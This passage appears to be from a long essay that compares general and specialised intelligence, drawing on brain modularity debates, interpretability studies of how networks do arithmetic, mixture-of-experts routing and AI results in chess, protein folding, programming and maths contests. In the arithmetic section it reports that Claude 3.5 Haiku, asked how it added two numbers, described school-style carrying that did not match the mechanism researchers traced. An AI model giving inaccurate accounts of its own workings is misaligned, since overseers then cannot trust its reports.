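Psychologists and neuroscientists have had a similar argument about the brain. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argued that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems, such as finding food, choosing a mate and avoiding predators. They expected natural selection to have divided mental work in the same way that it produced a heart to pump blood and a liver to remove poisons.

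Their clearest example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes if there is an eagle, and stand up and search the grass for a snake. An all-purpose call would be less useful because the monkeys wouldn't know which of these to do.

Cosmides and Tooby went further and argued that a mind with only domain-general mechanisms could not have evolved at all. They gave three reasons:

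1. What counts as a mistake differs between domains. Avoiding relatives is a good rule for choosing a mate and a bad one for deciding whom to help.
2. Some of the consequences that matter for evolution emerge over many generations, so nobody can learn about them within a lifetime.
3. A system without specialised knowledge has far too many possibilities to consider. With ten options at each step, there are already ten billion plans of ten steps.

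These are good reasons to think that evolution supplied much of what people want and fear, but weaker evidence that it supplied separate algorithms. Engineers use the same algorithm, gradient descent, to train one network to translate and another to play chess, giving each a different measure of error. Evolution could have combined one learning algorithm with many inherited rewards and aversions. Those rewards and aversions would also provide the information that takes generations to emerge. The third argument rules out a learner without assumptions, but a learner can have strong assumptions that are useful in many domains.

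It may also be hard to say where one domain ends. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* tentatively suggests that several related selection pressures acting at once could produce a fairly general mechanism. In many such cases, there may be no firm line between domain-specific and domain-general features.

Jacob Cannell defends nearly the opposite view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He thinks people inherit a learning system, a set of rewards, a rough layout of the brain and a few simple circuits, and learn nearly everything else. One of his arguments is that the genome is too small to list the connections of a large brain. The human genome holds about six billion bits, and LeCun's upper estimate for the brain's wiring was roughly 500,000 times as large. Genes therefore can't specify each connection separately, but they could still determine most of the wiring, because a short program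 can generate a large and intricate structure.

Experiments on rewired brains are stronger evidence. In a 2000 study, Sharma and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed cells that respond to edges, as the visual cortex does, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Unlike in LeCun's imaginary baby, neighbouring points in a scene still tended to arrive close together, because the operation did not thoroughly shuffle the signals. Cannell also cites blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in regions that sighted people use for vision.

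The main evidence for inherited modules is that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone. In adults, damage to one region of the visual cortex can destroy the ability to recognise faces but leave object recognition mostly intact, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. Some abilities, such as a basic understanding of objects, also appear very early in infancy.

But a specialised region may still depend on experience. DragonGod notes that six-month-old babies are about as good at telling monkey faces apart as human ones, while nine-month-olds are better with human faces. DragonGod treats this narrowing as evidence against general algorithms for perception, but it seems to me equally good evidence for a general learner that specialises in whatever faces it sees. In a 2017 experiment at Harvard, monkeys raised without seeing any faces developed regions for other categories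 but not the usual face-selective ones. That is hard to explain if the face region is fully formed at birth, but it doesn't rule out an inherited bias about where such a region will form.

### How a small network adds

Researchers can examine a neural network much more thoroughly than a brain, because they can read and change every weight. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost completely how a small transformer does *modular addition*, which is how we add hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Their network had to give the sum of two numbers from 0 to 112, minus 113 if the sum was 113 or more. For 60 and 80, which add up to 140, the answer is 27.

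The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. It places each number on a circle, and each step from one number to the next is a turn of $k/113$ of the full circle. With $k = 14$, the number 60 is at 156° and 80 is at 328°. The network combines the two angles using standard trigonometric identities, such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

The angles add up to 484°, which is the same direction as 124°, and 27 is the number at 124°.

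The network does this on five circles at once, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

over the five values of $k$. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. The table shows the scores for three possible answers to 60 + 80, with all the circles weighted equally for simplicity.

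| Circle ($k$) | Score for 27 | Score for 28 | Score for 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| **Total** | **5.00** | **−1.97** | **1.40** |

On the first circle alone, 19 would score almost as high as 27, because the two numbers are eight steps apart and eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn of 113. The other circles distinguish the two numbers.

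Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the computation. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and at first memorised their answers. It soon got all of those pairs right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data. The rotation method then developed gradually, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply once a training penalty on large weights had removed the memorised answers. This didn't happen without a penalty or similar pressure towards simple solutions. The same learning algorithm produced something like Alice's list and then something like Beth's map.

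The learned algorithm generalizes to thousands of sums it never saw in training, but it is still very narrow. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the algorithm's Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

Even for this simple task, training doesn't always find the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation method the Clock and found that similar networks often learned another method, the Pizza. A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints for 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all lie on the line from 2 to 8, and all three sums come to 4. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every such line. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles in parallel. Small changes to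 a network's design were enough to switch it between the two methods, even with the same training data.

### Arithmetic in language models

A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, so it could have learned something much less tidy than a single general algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and concluded that the models add, subtract, multiply and divide with a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more likely.

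Together, such rules can pick out a single number. Suppose other neurons favour answers between 140 and 160 and answers that end in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three rules. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (around 1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough for the model to do the arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern of this kind.

Anthropic researchers found a similar mixture in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another works out the last digit exactly, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn at school, rather than the method they had found.

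The entry for 6 plus 9 does only one small job, but the model uses it in many other contexts. It used the entry to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The model also used the entry to predict the finishing time of an astronomical measurement.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer case of sharing. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't rotate around that circle as the small network did. The same 28 neurons do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. These neurons also use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal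 numbers, rather than 12 or 7.

Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by transplanting activity from one problem to another. When they copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14. Even when the model had answered a month question incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the transplant still produced the right sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

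The findings about heuristics and shared neurons are compatible. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation, so more than half also served at least one other. A collection of narrow rules can act as a module that many tasks use. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a small model learned to build on such a module. To add two variables, it looks up their values and passes them to the same circuit that adds ordinary numbers.

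However, different models may not share a method. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that language models learn similar wave-like representations of numbers but can use them in fundamentally different ways. Some models also do something closer to school arithmetic. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research in which models had separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. It also describes a model that added ten-digit numbers and, when it was wrong, was often off by one because of a carrying error.

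Shared components also appear in tasks that don't involve numbers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it uses largely the same components for "opposite", and separate ones determine the language of the answer. All the language models in these studies are much less capable than today's best, so newer models may share more or fewer components.

### What do the experts in a mixture of experts do?

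Many large language models have an architecture that looks like an ensemble of specialists. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, in place of one large one. A *router* gives each expert a score for the current token, and only those with the highest scores process it. The layer's output is then

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the token's representation, $T$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it. A model of this kind may use only 2 to 15% of its weights for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than an ordinary network of the same size.

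Researchers have found little sign that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model divide work by subject, with one handling medicine and another law, as the name suggests. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that one model sent biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers to nearly the same mix of experts. The clearest pattern was in code, where the spaces that indent a line always went to the same experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that the model uses whatever the subject.

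In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that experts specialise in small operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that a typical expert has several unrelated specialities. For each expert, they identified the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, and they sorted all such features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one if each expert had a single subject and about 17 if the features were random.

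The two results may differ because Lasy and colleagues examined which tokens the router sends to an expert, while Herbst and colleagues examined the tokens on which the expert has a large effect. An expert could receive many kinds of token but have a large effect on only a few of them.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts end up with such mixed jobs. Two unrelated features rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both without confusing them. Training also usually penalises a router that overuses some experts. If a batch of training text is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread medical tokens over all the experts to avoid the penalty.

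Experts have mixed jobs partly because of how engineers train these models. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports that adding a training objective that matches experts to tasks produced a clear division of labour, with about the same accuracy. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, routers often pass over experts in the same model that would have predicted the next token better. A mixture of experts is mainly a way to save computation, and the boundaries between experts are a poor guide to how knowledge is divided within the model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) instead looks for specialisation in individual neurons, both within experts and across them.

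### Is in-context learning a general algorithm?

The strongest candidate for a general learned algorithm is *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt says that 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 7 and 3 becomes 9, a good model will find the rule "double it and add 3" and answer that 10 becomes 23. Gradient descent produced a procedure that finds the rule from the examples, rather than storing the rule as the answer to this prompt, so the learned algorithm is itself a learning algorithm.

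How general the procedure is depends on whether it uses the examples only to select a skill the model already has or to work out a rule that is new to the model. The first case is like an experienced cook recognising a pancake from two lines of a recipe, which teaches the cook very little about cooking.

A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post about Anthropic's research, suggests testing this by disguising addition problems with an unfamiliar code and measuring how much the model improves as it sees more examples. Researchers could also check whether the model's existing components for addition become active. If they do, the model has learned the code from the prompt but is still using an old skill to add.

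There is good evidence of real learning in narrow settings. Zhong and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks trained to fit straight lines to examples in their input rediscover known statistical methods. Such a network can fit lines it has never seen, but it may be useless for anything else. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers on random programs, and these models could learn a much wider range of patterns, but only in fairly short sequences.

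The world models that GPT-6 Astra formed in ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that in-context learning can now be very broad. I think this counts against the idea that capable models only select from a fixed set of skills. But this breadth doesn't show that a single mechanism is responsible, because learning the rules of a game, picking up a writing style and fitting a line might use different circuits that all take examples as input.

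### How to tell the hypotheses apart

Three kinds of experiment would give different results for a compact algorithm, a fixed set of specialists and a general learner that creates specialists.

| Experiment | Compact algorithm | Fixed specialists | Learner that creates specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the system in one domain | Most other domains improve | Other domains stay the same | New domains may become easier to learn, but old skills stay the same |
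| Damage a small part | Nearly everything gets worse | One domain gets worse | One domain gets worse, and the system may relearn it |
| Introduce a new domain | Good results as soon as it has the facts | Failure | Poor results at first, then rapid improvement |

The components in the arithmetic results are narrower than a compact algorithm but useful in more than one domain, so they don't fit neatly into any category. Disabling the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B should make it worse at months, weekdays, hours and sums, but there is no reason to expect it to affect the model's recall of facts such as the capital of France. The model seems to have something like a library of small routines, which it combines differently for different tasks. A general learner could well produce such a library, because reusing a routine takes fewer weights than learning it again for every subject.

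Whether the routines in a library count as one algorithm depends on how much detail we include when we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. It compares that algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that certain sets of remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In both kinds of network, each circle narrows down the possible answers, and together the circles leave only one. Zhong and colleagues saw two algorithms because they were comparing the steps the networks use to compute this.

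Whether a system runs one algorithm or many depends on how much detail we use to describe it. A thousand specialist programs become a single program if someone puts them in one file with a menu, and everything a person does can be described as "try to do what works". In a detailed enough description, no two neurons do quite the same thing. The question has a useful answer only if we ask how much of the detail two skills have in common.

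Kolmogorov complexity gives one way to make this precise. If $A$ and $B$ are the procedures for two skills, the amount they share is roughly

$$K(A) + K(B) - K(A, B)$$

where $K(A, B)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces both. Two procedures of 1,000 bits each share about 800 bits if a program of 1,200 bits can produce the pair. A compact intelligence would have a large overlap between almost any two skills, while an ensemble of unrelated specialists would have almost none.

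Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, but transplant experiments like those by Feucht and colleagues show some of the overlap. To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 with a routine it also uses for questions about weekdays. Weekday questions don't use the fact that August is the eighth month or the step that turns 14 into February, and the model often makes mistakes in that last step.

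## Do specialised systems outperform general ones?

A system that learns many tasks can reuse some of what it learns, as Llama-3.1-8B does with its addition routine. It also needs the capacity to store a lot of knowledge that helps with only one task.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the disadvantages of generality to outweigh its advantages. They point out that evolution and markets often reward specialists, and that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The second point assumes that training on one task doesn't help with the others, and nobody proposes training on infinitely many tasks. Experiments could test the narrower claim that, given the same total computation and data, a system trained for one task performs better on it than a system trained for many.

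### What counts as the same budget?

Suppose a learner can train on a million examples, and an example from another task teaches it a tenth as much as one from the target task. A specialist trains on a million target examples. A generalist that takes half its examples from other tasks gets the equivalent of 550,000. The specialist does better whenever examples from other tasks teach less than examples from its own, so the claim that specialised systems outperform general ones is almost true by definition when data for the target task are plentiful.

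A specialised system often has too few examples of its task to use the same training budget as a general one. Suppose only 100,000 examples of the task exist. A general system can train on those and add ten million examples from elsewhere. If each of these is worth a tenth of a task example, the general system has the equivalent of 1.1 million task examples.

It is also unclear how a fair test should account for computation. A company that needs a hundred tasks done could train one large system or a hundred small ones for the same total price. Each small system would then have a hundredth of the large one's budget, so the test could compare either the totals or the amounts per task.

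"Specialised" is ambiguous too. A developer can specialise a system's training data, for example by using only chess games, or its architecture, for example by giving a network connections that suit images. A developer can also start with a general model and, when it is run, add tools or a search procedure suited to one task. Many of the best-known specialised systems combine all three, which makes it hard to know which of them helped.

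### Tasks that compete and tasks that cooperate

*Negative transfer* occurs when learning one task makes a system worse at another. Gradient descent adds up the weight changes that would improve each task. If translation would benefit from raising a certain weight by 3 and chess from lowering it by 2, the weight rises by 1, so translation improves more slowly and chess gets worse. A larger network has more weights, so it can more easily use different ones for each task. *Positive transfer* occurs when learning one task makes a system better at another, because the tasks share structure that the system has to learn only once.

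In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019), Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues at Google trained one network to translate between English and 102 other languages, using 25 billion pairs of sentences. On more than 30 languages with little training text, it scored about five points higher on average than separate networks trained for each language, as measured by BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 based on overlap with human translations. It did worse than the separate networks on the languages with the most text.

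Limited capacity explains much of that loss. In the same year another Google team, Huang, Cheng and colleagues, trained a network with 6 billion weights on more than 100 languages, and it translated better than all the separate networks, which had about 350 million weights each. Because the large network was 17 times the size of each separate one, the comparison is unfair for someone who wants only French. For someone who wants all the languages, though, the large network gives better translations with about a sixth of the total weights.

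Standley, Zamir and colleagues came closer to comparing systems on a fixed budget in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2020). They trained networks on five visual tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges, and limited the computing time available to run them. A single network for all the tasks often did worse than a separate network for each, but the best arrangement was usually a few networks, each handling tasks that helped one another. Which tasks belonged together changed with the amount of data and the size of the network, so the best grouping for one budget may be wrong for a larger one.

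Robotics is short of data because someone usually has to operate a robot to record each example. In 2023 a group of laboratories pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot for the Open X-Embodiment project. In laboratories with small datasets, a fairly small network trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. In laboratories with a lot of data, the same network did no better than one trained on the laboratory's data alone, but a much larger network trained on the pool did better. Translation shows the same pattern.

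A later system, π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence (2025), cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It was trained on only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household work, and 97.6% of the examples in its first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and web images. It performed clearly worse when the developers left out the data from other robots.

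### AlphaFold and its successors

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. At an international contest in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbone of a typical protein with an error of about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The next best entry had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 2 was specialised in all three ways. Its main training data were about 170,000 protein structures determined by experiment. Its architecture revises estimates for three amino acids at a time, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If the first is close to the second and the second to the third, the first can't be far from the third. When given a protein, the system also looks up its evolutionary relatives, because two positions that tend to mutate together are probably touching.

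DeepMind trained the specialist's final network in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, using thousands of times less computation than outside estimates give for GPT-4. This result is stronger than the fixed-budget claim requires, at least against models trained mainly on text. It is weaker evidence about generalists trained on as many protein structures, and the later history of the field is more favourable to them.

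AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, handles proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues reported that it was far more accurate than the leading programs for fitting drugs to proteins, and much better than those designed for DNA and RNA. Someone who believed in negative transfer might have expected the opposite, but all these molecules obey the same physics, so they have plenty of structure in common. AlphaFold 3 is more specialised than a chatbot, but more general than the programs it beat.

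AlphaFold 2's specialised architecture may also matter less than it seemed to in 2021. Apple's SimpleFold (2025) uses mostly standard transformer layers and comes close to AlphaFold 2 on common tests. It made up for weaker built-in assumptions by training on more data, around nine million structures, but most of these were predictions by earlier specialised programs, including AlphaFold.

### Chess engines and language models

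In August 2025 eight language models played a chess tournament organised by Google's Kaggle. OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen, who was commenting, put its strength at about 1200 on the Elo scale, the level of a casual club player. The best chess engines have ratings above 3500. Under the Elo formula, a player who is $d$ points weaker can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

points per game. For a gap of 2,300 points that is about one point in half a million games. Engine ratings and human ratings come from different pools of players, so the figure is only a rough guide. Models have improved enormously since then, and today's may play far better.

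The engine needed much less computation to develop than o3 did, and it runs on a phone. It also has a search procedure designed for chess, so the result doesn't show what held the language models back. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind helped to answer that question in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They trained a transformer with 270 million weights on ten million games, with Stockfish, the leading engine, evaluating every legal move. Without looking ahead, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

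The network had a fairly standard transformer architecture and no search, so its specialisation was almost entirely in the data. This was enough for it to play fast chess better than most grandmasters. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, and it was weaker than Stockfish, so search still gives some advantage. It also learned chess from Stockfish, much as SimpleFold learned from AlphaFold.

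### Language models for finance and medicine

A specialist has an obvious advantage in subjects that are rare in ordinary text, such as proteins and chess, but finance isn't one of them. In March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. Slightly more than half of its training text was financial, much of it from the company's own archives. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on several of the same tasks. GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of a set of questions about figures in company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT.

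GPT-4 clearly overtook Bloomberg's model, which was trained for finance, but this doesn't refute the claim that specialised models do better on a fixed budget. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training took something like a hundred times as much computation. A bank choosing a model in late 2023 still had good reason to prefer GPT-4. Testing whether financial text was a good use of Bloomberg's budget would have required training a second model of the same size on general text.

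In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jeong, Garg and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison, testing each medical language model against the general model it was built from. The medical model had received all of the general model's training, plus more on medical text. When both were given three worked examples before each question, the medical model did better in only 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest.

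Here the specialised models had more training than the general ones and still usually did no better. The general models' training data probably already included a lot of medical text, so adding more helped little, and the extra training may have damaged other skills that the questions required. Specialised data seem to help most in areas that general training covered poorly.

### Programming contests

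OpenAI made the best-known comparison of this kind with its own systems. It trained a general reasoning model, o1, and then adapted it into o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The adaptation added further training on programming problems and a hand-designed procedure for choosing among the model's answers. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the effect of each addition separately, using ratings on Codeforces, a programming website.

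| System | What changed | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | General reasoning model | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, model alone | More training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi with a simple filter | Rejects programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, complete | Full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3, early version | Later model, no hand-designed procedure | 2724 |

"Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models" compares o1-ioi, a version of OpenAI's o1 specialised for programming contests, with o3, a later general model. Specialised training raised o1's CodeForces rating by 134 points, and a hand-designed procedure for generating and selecting solutions at test time added another 407. o3's rating was 510 points higher than that of the complete o1-ioi system. On the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 and o3 scored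 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

The engineers designed a procedure for o1-ioi that divided each problem into parts, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part, grouped those with the same outputs, and chose up to 50 to submit. For o3, they generated about 1,000 candidates per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. It would write a simple but slow solution and compare its output with that of its faster solution.

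o3 used fewer candidates but had much more training, so the comparison doesn't test the fixed-budget claim either. It does show that a specialist's lead can disappear quickly, because the next model may bring as large a gain as tuning the current one for a contest. o3 had also been trained on programming, which makes up a large part of reasoning models' training.

General models have continued to improve. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that OpenAI trained no custom model for the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, and that its system would have placed sixth among 330 human contestants. At a university contest that September, a group of OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the system chose its own submissions without any special procedure. In 2026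 an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, with 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of extra software that let it use more computation.

Adding tools and search when a model is used still makes a big difference. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) raised gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold level on the 2025 IOI problems by generating many programs and clustering them by behaviour. In the group's later tests, single attempts by this model earned only 40.7% of the points, while a gold medal required about 73%.

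### A specialist and its general relatives

Most of that group then built specialised models, which allow a closer comparison. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) started with Nemotron-3-Nano, a small general model from Nvidia. They fine-tuned it on 1.2 million worked solutions from a larger general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then rewarded it for programs that passed all the tests. The table gives the results of single attempts on three sets of problems.

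| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, general | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano, specialised | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, general | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 5.2, general | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Specialised training more than doubled Nano's score on all three and brought it roughly level with Ultra, although Nano uses only 3 billion of its weights for each token and Ultra uses 55 billion. For someone who can run only a small model, this is strong evidence that a specialist is better at its own task. The result is also close to the fixed-budget claim, if the budget means the computation used to run the model.

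Someone who can run a large model is better off with a general one. GLM 5.2, a general model, beat the specialist by a wide margin on all three sets, and Nano's general teacher stayed ahead on two of them. Ficek and colleagues gave Ultra the same kind of training, using solutions by GLM 5.2, and it reached 59.4% on the IOI problems, still below its teacher. These specialists learned most of their new skill by imitating general models, so their low training cost leaves out the much larger cost of training their teachers.

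A version of Ultra prepared for the 2026 IOI scored 535.4 out of 600 under contest conditions, using up to 760 graphics processors. The best human scored 498.27. In later runs, the specialised model used the team's standard search procedure instead of the one prepared for the contest. It averaged 521.72 and scored as high as 545.8. The contest-specific search procedure therefore made little difference, and possibly none.

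### The Mathematical Olympiad

AI entries at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shifted from specialised systems to general ones within a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two systems built for mathematics. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. IT-Online reports that together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took days.

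In 2025 DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini, a general language model, in the International Mathematical Olympiad, using a mode called Deep Think that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. It reached the gold-medal standard (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*), and OpenAI reported the same score with an experimental model. Both models solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold*. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that his company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology" (quoted in Willison).

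DeepMind's entry was partly specialised. According to The Decoder, the developers gave it a selection of good solutions to past IMO problems and some general advice on how to approach them. But a DeepMind researcher said afterwards that a version without this help could reach the same score, which suggests that the specialisation contributed little.

Computing power probably contributed much more. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5% on the same problems, and *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, found that every model it had tried scored below 40%. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the organisers couldn't confirm how much computing power the winning systems had used, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the general systems of 2025 were more efficient than the specialists of 2024 or simply used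 more computing power.

Specialised systems kept improving too. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built around Lean, also solved five problems in 2025, and its proofs had the advantage of being checkable by computer. General models have since gained the same advantage by learning to write Lean.

By 2026 an IMO gold medal no longer distinguished the best models. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that leading models had perfect scores on that year's problems, and describes a test to find the cheapest model that could still win gold.

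### What each answer costs

DeepSeek V4 Flash won that test, scoring 30 points out of 42 for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much, or roughly $17, for the same six problems. The threshold for gold was 29, so one slightly worse proof could have put DeepSeek below it. Both models are general, so prices can vary this much even without specialisation.

When a small specialist and a large generalist are equally accurate, the specialist is usually cheaper to run, but the savings have to cover the cost of developing it. Suppose a company can train a specialist for $50,000 that handles a request for 0.1 cents, while a general model costs 1 cent per request. The specialist saves 0.9 cents per request and pays for itself after about 5.6 million requests. If the general model's price falls to 0.2 cents, the break-even point rises to 50 million requests. A company that sorts every email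 it receives may well reach that volume, but a law firm that reviews a few thousand contracts a year won't.

A faster but less accurate model can also make a system better, provided its answers can be checked. For the live IOI run, Ficek and colleagues compressed their model by storing its weights less precisely. Its single-attempt score on the previous year's problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8%, but it generated text 3.7 times as fast. The team accepted the loss because the faster model could generate more candidate solutions within the time limit, and they could use the contest's grader to find the ones that worked.

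### When a general system writes the specialist

A general system can build a specialised one instead of handling every request itself, which changes the comparison between the two. If a language model writes a good route planner, for example, the planner can then answer billions of requests with very little computation for each.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines general language models with scoring code specific to each problem. A person supplies a program and a way to score it. Gemini models suggest changes to the program, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go back into the prompts for the next round. Because the scoring is automatic, the method works only on problems where a computer can measure success.

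One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The method that students learn takes 64 multiplications. Applying a famous trick that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48, for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows for larger matrices, because one can cut them into 4-by-4 blocks and apply the same method at every level. A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 has five levels, so the counts are

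$$49^5 \approx 282 \text{ million} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 48^5 \approx 255 \text{ million},$$

a reduction of about 10%.

DeepMind had already built a specialist for this task, AlphaTensor (2022), which only searched for ways to multiply matrices. It improved on Strassen's count for 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic limited to the values 0 and 1, but not for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve went further with a method that also works on scheduling and chip design, but it used much stronger language models, so the budgets were again unequal. Google also reported that one of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. That rule is a short piece of code that runs without a language model.

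The *minimum spanning tree* problem is a more recent example. Suppose a company knows the price of each possible cable link between some towns and wants the cheapest set of links that joins them all. A simple method goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and adds each one unless it would close a loop. Sorting the links takes more than linear time, so the work per link grows slowly with the size of the network.

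*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes what theorists knew before November 2026. A randomised method could solve the problem in linear time. The best method without randomness exceeded linear time by a factor of at most about 4 for any network that could physically exist. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois explain that a proposed tree could also be checked in linear time. Whether the tree could be found in linear time without randomness had been an open question for decades.

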